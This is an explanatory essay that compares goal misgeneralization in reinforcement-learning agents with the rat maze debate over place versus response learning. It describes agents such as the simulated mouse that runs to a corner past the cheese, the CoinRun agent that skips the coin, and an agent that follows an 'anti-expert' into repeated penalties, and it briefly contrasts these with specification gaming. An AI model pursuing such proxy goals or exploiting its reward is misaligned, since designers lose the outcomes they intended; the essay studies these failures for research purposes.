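# What maze experiments on animals suggest about goal misgeneralization in AI

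## What is goal misgeneralization, and what is the place-or-response question?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system masters a task in training and still acts skilfully after conditions change, but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the training reward was correct. The place-or-response question is whether a rat that reliably finds food in a maze has learned where the food is or which way to turn. It dates from the 1940s, and experimental psychologists argued over it for a decade. A perfect record in training is not enough to tell what the AI system or the rat has learned.

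Some AI researchers now borrow directly from the animal work. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used a model partly inspired by psychologists' theories of associative learning to predict which objects their maze-running agents would pursue in unfamiliar mazes.

### Reinforcement learning and the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning (RL), an algorithm trains an agent to obtain more of a numerical reward. At each step the agent observes its situation and acts, and a reward function written by the designers scores the result. The agent's policy is the trained rule that turns its observations into actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. At first the agent acts more or less at random. The algorithm then makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than usual. Later rewards count for less. A reward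 of 1 that arrives after t steps has the value γ^t, where γ is a number a little below 1. If γ is 0.9 and reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, cheese ten steps away is worth about 0.35 and cheese twenty steps away about 0.12, so the agent does better by taking shorter routes.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated mouse to reach a piece of cheese in newly generated mazes. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. Once the mouse was good at the task, the researchers put the cheese in random places, and the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner. It could find its way through mazes it had never seen, but it had learned the wrong destination. Another of their agents, which was supposed to collect a coin in a video game called CoinRun, ran past the coin to the end of the level.

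Langosco and colleagues therefore separate a failure of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible, from a failure of goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both in one agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered around the obstacles as well as before, but it followed the anti-expert and collected one penalty after another. It did so even though its observations included its past rewards, which indicated that something had gone wrong.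 An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made the outcome worse.

Goal misgeneralization is different from specification gaming, in which an AI exploits a flaw in its reward function. If a programmer had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, a mouse that ran to the corner would be doing what its reward favoured, and the programmer would have to rewrite the reward function. In the experiment of Langosco and colleagues, the mouse was rewarded only for reaching the cheese. That reward function was correct during training and would have been correct in the new mazes too, so rewriting it could not help. The problem was that the difference between cheese and corner never mattered during training.

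The corner is an example of a proxy goal: an unintended goal that earns about as much reward as the intended one during training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the idea an exact form, with a mouse whose cheese usually lies in the top left corner. They call each maze layout a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal:

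argmax V_proxy ⊆ argmax V_true

Here V is a policy's expected discounted reward in that level, and argmax gives the policies with the highest V. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the algorithm cannot increase the reward by changing a policy that takes that path. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible result on the true goal by more than a chosen amount. Moving the cheese away from the corner makes the level distinguishing, because a mouse that heads for the corner now loses reward.

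Langosco and colleagues use probabilities to distinguish an agent that has a goal from one that is just moving oddly. They compare how likely the agent's path would be if it were maximising some reward function with how likely it would be if it were following an arbitrary policy. Under their definition, goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little reward in the new conditions and its paths are, on average, more probable on the assumption that it has a goal. Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers learning systems without RL, but they require that the system still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task. Without that requirement, an agent that had lost the ability to do the task would count as having the wrong goal. They also state that a system can have a goal in their sense without internally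 representing it or desiring it. Because the word describes behaviour, it is easier to use for both rats and neural networks.

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization can arise only if two conditions hold. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new settings, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. Both conditions are easy to meet in any complicated environment. Even when both hold, whether the agent adopts the proxy depends mostly on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learner to arrive at some rules more readily than at others that fit the data equally well.

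Goal misgeneralization becomes more serious as systems become more capable, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about states its designers would never have chosen, whereas an incompetent agent causes accidents. Brown and Young consider the problem pressing for the most advanced AI systems because these go through several kinds of training in turn: prediction of text, imitation of good examples, RL on human judgments, and RL on tasks with checkable answers. Developers intend some of these stages to shape the values the system acts on. Nobody yet has a good theory of what a system will pursue after the whole sequence when it meets situations that were not in its training.

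### What Hull and Tolman thought a rat learns

Psychologists had noticed a similar gap between performance and learning much earlier. By the 1940s they agreed that a hungry rat makes fewer and fewer wrong turns if it runs through a maze every day with food at the end, but they disagreed about what had changed in the rat.

Clark L. Hull of Yale University held that learning joins a stimulus to a response. When a hungry rat reaches a junction, happens to turn right, and soon afterwards eats, the fall in its hunger strengthens the connection between the sight and feel of that junction and turning right. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949*, Hull described the effect as "an increment to a tendency for that stimulus to evoke that response". He gave the strength of the resulting habit as 1 − 10^(−aN), where N is the number of evenly spaced rewarded trials and a is a constant. Each rewarded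 trial closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to full strength, so the habit grows quickly at first and then levels off. In the simplest version of the theory, the tendency to act equals habit multiplied by drive, which here is hunger, so a rat with a strong habit and no hunger stays where it is.

On this account, food reinforces the turn, and the rat needs no record of where the food is. Hull recommended thinking of the animal as a "self-maintaining robot" to avoid reading human thoughts into it. Still, the encyclopedia article *Hull, Clark L* explains that he accepted purpose and knowledge as fair descriptions of behaviour and tried to derive them from smaller stimulus-response events. He supposed that part of the response to food comes to occur early in the run and produces internal stimuli that guide the animal towards the goal as if it had a purpose.

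Edward C. Tolman, at Berkeley, thought that a rat learns how the parts of its surroundings are connected. In *Place vs. Response Learning*, a history of the dispute, Goodman (2021) describes Tolman's basic unit as an association between one stimulus and another, such as between a junction approached in a certain way and the alley it leads to. Together, these associations form what Tolman called a cognitive map. A rat with a map can work out a response it has never made, such as a shortcut or a route from a new starting point. Tolman also allowed that maps vary. A broad map supports new routes, while a narrow "strip-map" covers little more than the path from start to food. A rat with a strip-map may therefore behave in a changed maze much as a rat with one of Hull's habits would, which matters when interpreting results.

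The two theories are hard to tell apart when stated loosely, and Tolman came to see this as a defect in his own. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) asked what it means to say that a rat expects food at location L. Tolman's earlier writings implied roughly this definition: a hungry rat that was trained on path P will run down it when placed there again. The three rejected this because a follower of Hull could accept all of it and just replace "expectation" with "response tendency". Under their new definition, a rat expects food at L if, when the experimenter blocks path P and opens several others, it takes the path that points straight to L. The claim that a rat knows where the food is therefore had a testable meaning only when it was about conditions that differed from training.

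### The three plus-maze tasks

The plus-maze is a simple way to make such a change. It has four arms arranged in a cross. The rat starts from the north or south arm, and the food is at the end of the east or west arm. *Impaired Spatial Memory and Enhanced Habit Memory in a Rat Model* describes a typical arrangement in which a movable sheet of Plexiglas closes the arm opposite the start, so the rat reaches a T-junction and must turn left or right. In this arrangement, the room around the maze contains various things the rat can see.

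Tolman's laboratory devised two tasks for this apparatus. In the place task, the rat starts sometimes from the north and sometimes from the south, and the food stays in one arm, say the west. A rat that always turned right would find the food from the north but miss it from the south, so to succeed on every trial it has to reach the same location by different turns. In the response task, the start also varies, but the experimenter moves the food so that the same turn is always correct. If that turn is right, the food is in the west when the rat starts from the north and in the east when it starts from the south. A rat that always went west would fail on every run from the south. Experimenters compared how quickly rats learned each task, assuming that the faster kind of learning is the more natural one.

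Hugh Blodgett, a former student of Tolman's, and his colleague McCutchan took a different approach with the dual-solution task, in which the start and the food stay in the same places during training. Wherever it starts, a rat using a place strategy goes to the location where it found food, while a rat using a response strategy makes the same body turn. To find out which strategy a rat is using, the experimenter runs a probe trial, a test under changed conditions in which the two strategies would lead to different behaviour. For their probe, Blodgett and McCutchan moved the single landmark outside the maze, a reflective disc, to the other side of the room. This left some doubt, because running towards one conspicuous object could itself be a stimulus-response habit. Later laboratories put many objects around the maze, left them in place, and moved the rat's starting point to the opposite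 arm.

Suppose a rat always starts in the north and finds its food in the west. As it comes down the north arm it faces south, so west is on its right. On the probe trial it starts in the south and faces north, so west is on its left.

| Trial | Start | Rat with a place strategy | Rat with a response strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | North | Turns right, enters the west arm | Turns right, enters the west arm |
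| Probe | South | Turns left, enters the west arm | Turns right, enters the east arm |

The two rats in the training row make the same turn, enter the same arm and eat the same food. Their error counts can be identical, and more runs from the north would not tell the rats apart, because each run would fit both strategies. Packard acknowledges in *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* that Hull's theory and Tolman's both adequately explain how rats learn this version of the maze. The two theories predict different behavior only when the rat starts from the opposite arm.

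The early results conflicted. In 1946 Tolman's group found that rats learned the place task much faster, but in 1948 Blodgett and McCutchan found that most of their rats had learned the turn. The psychologist Frank Restle reviewed the evidence in 1957 and concluded that rats are by nature neither place learners nor response learners, and that further experiments to prove they were one or the other would be fruitless. That left the more useful question of which training conditions lead rats to learn each rule.

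### How far the two problems match

Shah and colleagues describe the general situation in terms that also fit the plus-maze. Training can produce either of two functions that both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one it produces depends on the learner's inductive biases and on chance, such as the random settings with which a neural network begins. For the rat, the functions are "go west" and "turn right", the training data are the runs from the north, and the test is the run from the south. For the simulated mouse, the functions are "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner", the training data are mazes with cheese in the corner, and the test is a maze with the cheese elsewhere. In the place task, a training run from the south with the food still in the west distinguishes the two functions, because a rat that turns right gets no food. A training maze with the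 cheese away from the corner does the same for the mouse, because running to the corner earns no reward.

Goal misgeneralization requires a designer who intended one rule and got another, but the psychologists had no intended rule. They simply recorded a rat that entered the east arm on the probe trial as a response learner. "Place" and "response" also don't correspond to good and bad outcomes. The mouse that went to the corner was, if anything, a place learner, and its designers wanted it to follow the cheese.

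A more serious objection is that both of the rat's strategies may serve the same goal of getting food. A rat that turns right into the empty east arm could want food as much as one that turns left into the west arm, but be mistaken about how to reach it. In that case the plus-maze distinguishes between two ways of pursuing the same goal, while goal misgeneralization concerns which goal is pursued. The simulated mouse went to its corner when there was cheese elsewhere in the maze. A closer match would be a rat that ran past visible food to reach the arm where food used to be.

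## How can a test show which rule was learned?

A probe trial can distinguish only between rules the experimenter has thought of. In the usual plus-maze probe, a rat that starts from the opposite arm and still enters the west arm counts as a place learner. But the rat may have learned to head west at the junction, wherever the junction is. As long as the maze stays in one spot, heading west and going to the old food location lead into the same arm. For this reason, *The impact of fornix lesions in rats on spatial learning tasks* labels a task of this kind "place/direction" learning.

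### Place or direction

Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews raised this objection in 1949 against Tolman's comparison of the place and response tasks. All the rats in Tolman's place task had reached ten errorless runs in a row, while only three of the eight in the response task did so within 72 trials. But the rats in the place task had also gone in a constant direction from the junction. Whyte (2009), in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats*, describes how Blodgett's group separated location from direction by moving a T-maze between positions in the room. For some rats, only the food's location stayed the same from trial to trial. For others, only the direction or only the turn stayed the same, and for the rest, some combination did. Rats for which only the location was constant made significantly more errors than any other group. The groups with a constant direction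 made the fewest.

Suppose a rat is trained to start in the north and find food at the end of the west arm. The experimenter then slides the whole maze west until its east arm ends where the west arm used to end. A rat that goes to the old food location will now enter the east arm. A rat that heads west will enter the west arm, and so will one that turns right as it did in training. Sliding the maze therefore distinguishes the place strategy from the other two, but it can't distinguish direction from response. Starting the rat from the south with the maze in its original position identifies the response strategy, because a rat that turns right will go east, while rats using place or direction will both go west.

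Whyte used four such changes on 33 rats. Each rat learned to swim from a fixed start in a T-shaped water maze and make the same turn to reach a hidden platform. After 16 trials, and again after 64, Whyte removed the platform, changed the position of the maze or the start, and watched each rat for 60 seconds. Each rat had the same kind of change both times.

| Change on the probe | Rules leading to each arm | After 16 trials | After 64 trials |
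|---|---|---|---|
| Maze shifted sideways (8 rats) | Place / response and direction | First choices evenly split; more time in the response and direction arm | All 8 entered the response and direction arm first; more time there |
| Maze turned by 90° (9 rats) | Place / response | 8 of 9 entered the response arm first; more time there | All 9 entered the response arm first; more time there |
| Start on the opposite side (8 rats) | Response / place and direction | 6 of 8 entered the response arm first; no clear difference in time | 7 of 8 entered the place and direction arm first; more time there |
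| Maze shifted and start on the opposite side (8 rats) | Direction / place and response | 6 of 8 entered the place and response arm first; no clear difference in time | First choices evenly split; more time in the direction arm |

The ordinary plus-maze probe starts the rat from the opposite side. By that test alone, seven of eight rats would have been classed as place learners after 64 trials. But when Whyte shifted the maze for another eight rats with the same training, all eight went first to the arm that did not contain the old location. Whyte attributes the apparent place learning to direction. This is an inference from one small group to another, since no rat took all four tests, but no other explanation is obvious.

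The rats' first choices and the time they spent in each arm also sometimes disagree. On the first shifted probe, four of the eight rats entered the place arm first, but all eight then spent more time in the other arm. A laboratory that recorded only first choices would have reported an even split between strategies.

In a second experiment, Whyte tested which rules 65 rats could learn at all. Whyte stopped any rat that had not made 18 correct choices out of 20 by trial 136. The platform stayed in one place in the room while the maze moved between two positions. When the positions were side by side, only one of eight rats succeeded. When the maze turned by 90° between them, all eight did. This is probably because the views from neighbouring positions overlap so much that the rat does not notice the maze has moved.

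Whyte points out that the rats that succeeded could have learned a turn for each starting view instead of a place, such as turning right when facing north and left when facing east. A pair of rules like this would also solve Tolman's original place task, in which the two starts face opposite directions. So rats can solve a task designed to force place learning in at least two other ways, by always heading in the same direction or by learning a turn for each starting view.

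Shifting the apparatus does not always give a clear answer either. In 2007 Hamilton and colleagues trained rats to find a hidden platform in a round pool, then removed the platform and slid the pool across the room. The rats swam to the same spot relative to the pool, not to the platform's old location in the room. Hamilton's group concluded that the rats were following a direction. *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space* offers another reading, in which the pool's walls define the position and the rat uses the room only to tell which side of the pool is which. When Hamilton's group made the walls transparent, rats did prefer the old location in the room. But Whyte reports that in a later study by Hamilton's group, this preference was present after 12 training trials and had begun to give way to direction by 24.

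### The sunburst maze

All these probes reuse the training maze. Tolman and colleagues wanted a stronger test, in which the rat had to choose a route it had never run. In their 1946 experiment, 56 female rats learned to cross a round table, go through a walled alley, and turn left, right and right again onto a long path to the food. The only light in the room was a 5-watt desk lamp six inches behind the food box, which shone down the last path.

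After each rat had made five complete runs, the experimenters blocked the alley, removed the food box and the rest of the route, and attached 18 new paths to the table at intervals of 10°. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Nineteen of the other 53 (36%) ran to the end of path 6, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Only 9% took either of the two paths closest to the blocked alley, where one might expect a rat with one of Hull's habits to go.

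An obvious objection is that the rats might simply have run towards the lamp, which stood almost exactly where the food had been. Tolman and colleagues anticipated this and replied that a rat on the last training path had faced the lamp head-on, whereas on path 6 the light came from 50° to one side. If that was similar enough to the training path to attract the rats, then paths 5 and 7, where the angles were 40° and 60°, should have attracted them too, but only five rats took those paths.

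Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, do not find this convincing. The rats explored for about three and a half minutes on average before choosing a path, so they had time to compare the views from several paths, and it is unclear how the lamp looked from each. Moving the lamp away from the food's location would have settled the question, but the experimenters never did this. The scoring also biased the results towards the food's side of the table. Six of the paths were shorter because the room was too small, and all six pointed away from the food. When a rat ran down one of these, the experimenters ignored that choice and counted its next one.

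The larger difficulty is that few later experiments have reproduced the result. Duvelle and Grieves gathered 13 published studies containing 47 experiments, including the original. Animals preferred the shortcut, at a rate above chance, in 17% of the experiments, preferred a path next to the blocked one in 32%, and had no preference in 26%. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, describes a close copy of the original experiment that Gentry, Brown and Kaplan ran in 1947. None of their rats took path 6, and 37.5% took one of the two paths beside the alley. Moving the lamp or using a brighter bulb made no difference. Tolman and colleagues had predicted that more training would lead the remaining rats to take the shortcut, but Gentry's rats still avoided it after nine extra runs.

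These later experiments mostly count against the lamp explanation as well. In 1948 Gentry's group trained 80 rats on a maze whose first stretch led away from both the food and the lamp. When the group blocked the route, more than half the rats took a path next to it, heading away from the light, and 5% took the shortcut. Birch and Korn did find some influence of the lamp in 1958. When they moved it to the other side of the room after 20 extra runs, every final choice was on that side. But across all 47 experiments, Duvelle and Grieves found a preference for a path leading to a light in only 6%, all with human subjects. They could not identify any single feature of the 1946 experiment that explains why its rats behaved so differently.

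In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson (2018) tested 60 people in a virtual sunburst maze, 20 in each of three conditions. According to Kim's table of their choices, four people took path 6 when a light stayed above the goal. With diffuse lighting, only one did, while seven took a path beside the blocked corridor. When the light was moved to the opposite side, six took a path beside the corridor and three took a path towards the light's new side. *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning* (2022) reports similar results from three more virtual experiments, in which people either followed the trained route or headed for the light.

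Wilson and Wilson also asked their participants to point to the goal. Duvelle and Grieves note that the group that most often took the shortcut pointed no more accurately than the others, and that people drew reasonable maps of the maze whether or not they had taken it. So someone can know where the goal is and still fail the probe. The same may be true of rats. The sunburst test puts them in an almost entirely new apparatus, where a frightened or curious rat may not be looking for food at all. In one of Birch and Korn's experiments, 53% of the rats never made a final choice. I therefore think the sunburst maze is poor evidence for cognitive maps and nearly as poor evidence against them. Duvelle and Grieves stress that the case for such maps rests on much other work.

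Brain recordings can rule out some of these explanations when counting the animals' choices cannot. Muir and Taube monitored head-direction cells, neurons that fire when the animal faces a particular way, while four rats performed a small version of the task. In 16 test sessions, the rats took the shortcut as their first choice only once. Yet the cells' preferred direction shifted by less than 1° on average between training and test. The rats had kept their sense of direction when the maze changed, so disorientation does not explain their errors.

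### Looking inside a maze-running agent

Brain recordings capture only a tiny fraction of a rat's neurons, and drugs that silence a brain region affect very many at once. In an artificial neural network, researchers can read every internal value and change any of them. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this with one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to control a simulated mouse. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. The mouse practised on 100,000 generated mazes for 200 million steps and received a reward of 10 whenever it reached the cheese.

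Mini and colleagues first tested the mouse's behaviour by placing the cheese outside the training region in about 5,000 mazes. Each maze had a "decision square" where the path to the cheese and the path to the top right corner divide. The mouse reached the cheese in 71% of the mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, was right 82% of the time. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helped to predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps between them. Nearby cheese apparently attracted the mouse even if the route to it was long.

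In a single maze, this mouse would have looked like either a cheese-seeker or a corner-seeker, depending on the maze. Mini and colleagues conclude that it has both goals and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues.

The researchers then looked for the cheese goal inside the network. The network turns an image of the maze into an action through a series of layers. Each layer produces a stack of grids called channels, and the numbers in the grids are called activations. A layer about halfway through produces 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with high activations at the cheese's position. When the cheese moved, the high activations moved with it.

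That correlation does not prove that the channels affect behaviour, so the researchers swapped activations between mazes. While the mouse stood at a decision square, they replaced the values in the 11 channels with values recorded in a different maze. The mouse's most likely move changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was at the same position in both mazes, and in 40% when it was at a different position. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's position.

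Next they edited the network by hand. Raising a single activation in one of these channels to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. This worked best for targets near the usual route to the top right corner and failed for many others. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network that they did not find must also track the cheese.

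They also computed the difference between the network's activations with the cheese in a maze and without it. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were absent. Adding the difference had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the corner drew the mouse further into the corner, while subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese difference and adding the corner difference at the same time produced both effects.

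Behaviour alone doesn't show why a mouse runs past cheese. It might fail to detect cheese outside the training region, or it might detect the cheese and go elsewhere. The 11 channels respond to the cheese's location even in positions it never occupied in training, which favours the second explanation. The edits also show that the mouse's attraction to the cheese and its attraction to the corner are at least partly separate inside the network, because the researchers could weaken one and strengthen the other.

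It is less certain that the channels represent a goal. They might only record where the cheese is, while another part of the network determines whether the mouse goes there. Changing them would redirect the mouse in either case. The same doubt applies to a rat with a cognitive map, but psychologists can at least make the rat want the food less and see whether it still goes there.

Follow-up work on the same network examined the last layer of grids, where some channels correspond to directions of movement. One channel has high activations when the path to the cheese leads up, and this signal is almost always right while the cheese is in the training region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the channel is often high because the path to the corner leads up, and the mouse goes up regardless of where the cheese is. Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner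 raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%, which shows that the channel contributes to the wrong turns. This is not a general fix, because those mazes seldom require the mouse to go up.

Later work suggests that other agents may be organised differently. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, based on a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examined an agent that had to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before it could reach a gem. When the researchers removed the locks and put each object in its own arm of a cross-shaped maze, the agent could go straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. In the network's first layer, some channels responded only to particular objects, but in later layers individual channels responded to all four objects at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the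 agent go for the green key first in 94% of trials.

According to the thesis, a large edit in any such experiment can push a network into states that it never reaches by itself, so the agent may change course through a different mechanism from the one that normally selects its target. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) has since extended this sort of analysis beyond targets to planning, in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

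### What a good probe requires

The test should give no reward. Leising and Blaisdell, in *Associative Basis of Landmark Learning and Integration in Vertebrates*, describe the standard practice in the water maze, where the experimenter removes the platform and measures how long the rat searches the part of the pool where the platform used to be. If the platform were still there, finding it would reward whichever route the rat took, and the next test would partly measure the effect of the last one. If the reward is food, the rat may also smell it. But unrewarded tests can teach the animal that the reward is gone, which is a reason to give few of them.

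The equivalent for a trained network is to stop updating it, as Mini and colleagues did, so that the test cannot alter the policy. Unlike a rat, the same network can then be tested thousands of times and be unchanged at the end. However, if the agent has a memory or observes its own past rewards, its behaviour can still shift within a single test.

The experimenter should also make several changes, one at a time. Each of Whyte's four probes leaves some pair of rules untested, so the results make sense only when read together. Leising and Blaisdell report that when experimenters rotate the landmarks around a water maze, rats search in a new spot that has the same relation to the landmarks. This rules out the smell of the platform and a memorised route as explanations. The sunburst test removed the old route, the food box and most of the familiar surroundings all at once, and it did not separate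 the lamp from the food's location, so nobody could say afterwards which change had mattered.

Researchers should decide how to score a probe before they run it. Tolman and colleagues discarded choices of the short paths, and the results for Whyte's rats depended on whether one counted first entries or time.

Finally, a probe needs many individuals. An average can hide differences between them. In Tolman's experiment, 36% of the rats took the shortcut and the rest went elsewhere, which is different from every rat having a weak tendency to take it. Results from small groups can also mislead, and one of the few later reports of shortcutting that Duvelle and Grieves found is based on four blind rats.

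Testing one AI agent's network in five thousand mazes shows a great deal about that network but very little about what its training usually produces. Finding that out requires training more networks. For instance, agents that learned to find an object by its colour or its shape can differ in which they follow, even if only the random starting values of their training were different. Mini and colleagues checked their behavioural findings on more than a dozen other networks, each trained with a different cheese region, and the findings mostly held, but their account of the 11 channels comes from a single network.

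## Is the learned behaviour aimed at a goal or is it a habit?

A rat that repeats its turn on the probe trial may not be looking for anything. On Hull's account, the junction simply triggers the turn. The objection that place and response learners differ only in their means assumes instead that both are still looking for food.

An experiment from 1908 suggests that rats can run by habit. Harvey Carr and John B. Watson trained rats until they ran quickly down a long alley, then shortened it, and the rats ran straight into the end wall. According to a history of laboratory mazes in Slate (2011), the study is nicknamed "kerplunk", and rats that Watson had blinded, deafened or deprived of their whiskers could still reach the food at the centre of a maze. Watson concluded that they ran by "chain reflex", guided by the feel of their own movements.

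The collisions show that the rats were not watching for the wall, but the rats may still have been running for the food. Someone crossing a dark room to reach the light switch can walk into a chair and still want the light. To find out whether a rat is running for the food, an experimenter has to change how much the rat wants it.

### Outcome devaluation

In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) call an action goal-directed if the animal acts on its knowledge that the action leads to a certain outcome and wants that outcome at the time. A habit is an action ingrained by past rewards, which the animal keeps performing even when it no longer wants the outcome.

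Outcome devaluation tests whether a learned behaviour is aimed at a goal or is a habit. The experimenter trains an animal to do something for a particular food. Then, away from the apparatus, the experimenter makes that food less attractive by letting the animal eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats the food. Finally, the experimenter returns the animal to the apparatus and records whether it still does what it learned. An animal that was acting to get the food should now perform the behaviour less, while an animal acting out of habit should carry on.

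The last step takes place without any food, so the rat never meets the unwanted pellet as a result of pressing the lever. Its new dislike of pellets therefore can't have altered the connection between the lever and the press. If it presses less than a rat that still wants pellets, it must be expecting a pellet and taking into account how little it wants one. If pressing still produced pellets, Hull could easily explain the drop, because an unwanted pellet would no longer strengthen the connection.

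A full rat is also less hungry, and in Hull's theory a weaker drive weakens every food-related habit. Experimenters can control for this by letting the comparison animals fill up on a different food. Both groups are then about equally hungry, but only one has had enough of the food it worked for.

### Devaluation in the plus-maze

Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*, combined this procedure with the usual probe trial. They trained 32 rats on the dual-solution task, with two chocolate-flavoured pellets as the reward. Seven rats did not learn the task within 52 trials, and the experimenters ran one incorrectly. The remaining 24 learned it in 38 trials on average.

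Each of the 24 rats then had two unrewarded probe trials on separate days, with a retraining session in between. The rat could eat chocolate pellets freely for an hour before one probe and its ordinary laboratory food before the other.

| Food eaten before the probe | Chose the place arm | Chose the response arm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary food | 14 | 10 |
| Chocolate pellets | 6 | 18 |

The split after ordinary food could easily be due to chance, but the split after chocolate pellets was statistically significant, and so was the difference between the two probes. The order of the probes did not matter. Nine of the 12 rats that had the chocolate probe first chose the response arm, as did nine of the 12 that had it second.

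Kosaki and colleagues conclude that many of the rats had learned both strategies. While the rats wanted the pellets, their knowledge of where the pellets were competed with their habit of turning. Once they had eaten enough, that knowledge no longer gave them a reason to go anywhere, so they turned out of habit.

The rats may instead have known where the chocolate was and avoided it because they no longer wanted it. They would then have entered the response arm by using a place strategy in reverse, not out of a turning habit. Kosaki and colleagues reply that when the same rats did want the pellets, they did not prefer the place arm nearly as strongly as they preferred the response arm here. They add that a rat with no appetite for the food has no need to choose an arm at all, so rats that were avoiding it should have taken longer. The rats took an average of 11.7 seconds after chocolate and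 9.8 seconds after ordinary food, a difference that was not significant.

Neither reply is decisive. A rat might know the place well and still turn out of habit when hungry, and a modest delay could easily be missed because the times varied so much from rat to rat. The second experiment is better evidence. Kosaki and colleagues destroyed the hippocampus, a brain structure that rats need for the place strategy, in 12 rats, and gave 10 others a sham operation that left it intact. They also put the maze in a room with uneven lighting and more conspicuous objects, because a pilot study had shown that rats in a plainer room seldom used the place strategy.

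The rats with an intact hippocampus mostly chose the place arm, and eating chocolate first slowed them down but did not change their choice. They clearly knew where the pellets had been, and they did not avoid the spot once they were full. The rats without a hippocampus mostly repeated the turn, whatever they had eaten, and chocolate did not slow them down. Corbit and Balleine had already shown that rats with this damage can still adjust their lever pressing to the value of a food, so the damage probably does not explain why these rats ignored the food's value.

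The results of the two experiments are not fully consistent. In the first, devaluation changed which arm the rats chose but not their speed, and in the second it changed their speed but not their choice. Kosaki and colleagues explain that the rats in the second room had never developed much of a turning habit, so they had no alternative to switch to. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the evidence that devaluation slowed intact rats more than damaged ones was marginal.

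An experiment on mice by De Leonibus and colleagues, which Kosaki and colleagues discuss, shows why the procedure matters. After long training, devaluation had no effect on mice that started from the usual arm but changed the choices of mice that started from the opposite arm. This could mean that the turn was goal-directed, but the procedure could also have weakened a habit directly. The experimenters made the food unpleasant over six days while maze training continued, so the mice repeatedly found food they disliked at the end of their usual run. A separate devaluation stage is meant to prevent this. Mice in another group, trained for 61 days, still made the turn after devaluation, whichever arm they started from.

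If Kosaki and colleagues are right, the place learner and the response learner do not have the same goal. The place learner acts to get food. The response learner may once have turned right to get food, but changing the food's value no longer affects the turn. This answers the objection about means and goals, but it exposes another weakness in the comparison with AI. An agent with a misgeneralized goal competently pursues the wrong thing, whereas a rat with a turning habit may not be pursuing anything.

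### Does a policy represent an outcome?

A policy does not have to represent an outcome. The simulated mouse that runs to the upper right corner might have learned something like a destination, or it might have learned only a large set of rules about which way to move in which surroundings.

Langosco and colleagues separate these cases by behaviour, using the comparison of probabilities in their definition of goal misgeneralization. An "agent" tries to maximise some reward function R, while a "device" follows some fixed policy d without aiming at anything. Since nobody knows which R or which d lies behind a path τ, each probability is an average over many candidates:

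p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here η is the weight given to each candidate in advance. A common choice makes p_agt(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), so paths that collect more reward are more probable. The path counts as goal-directed if p_agt is larger than p_dev.

Langosco and colleagues calculated both quantities in a small grid, where every square the agent could reach was a candidate goal. They considered a policy that had learned to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal, and three ways it might behave after a change. In the table, a smaller −log p means a more probable path.

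| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal under training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old goal location after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Has memorised one path and moves at random elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method therefore distinguishes a policy aimed at the wrong destination from one that only repeats a memorised route. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to decide how to weight the possible goals, and that the calculation soon becomes impossible in large environments.

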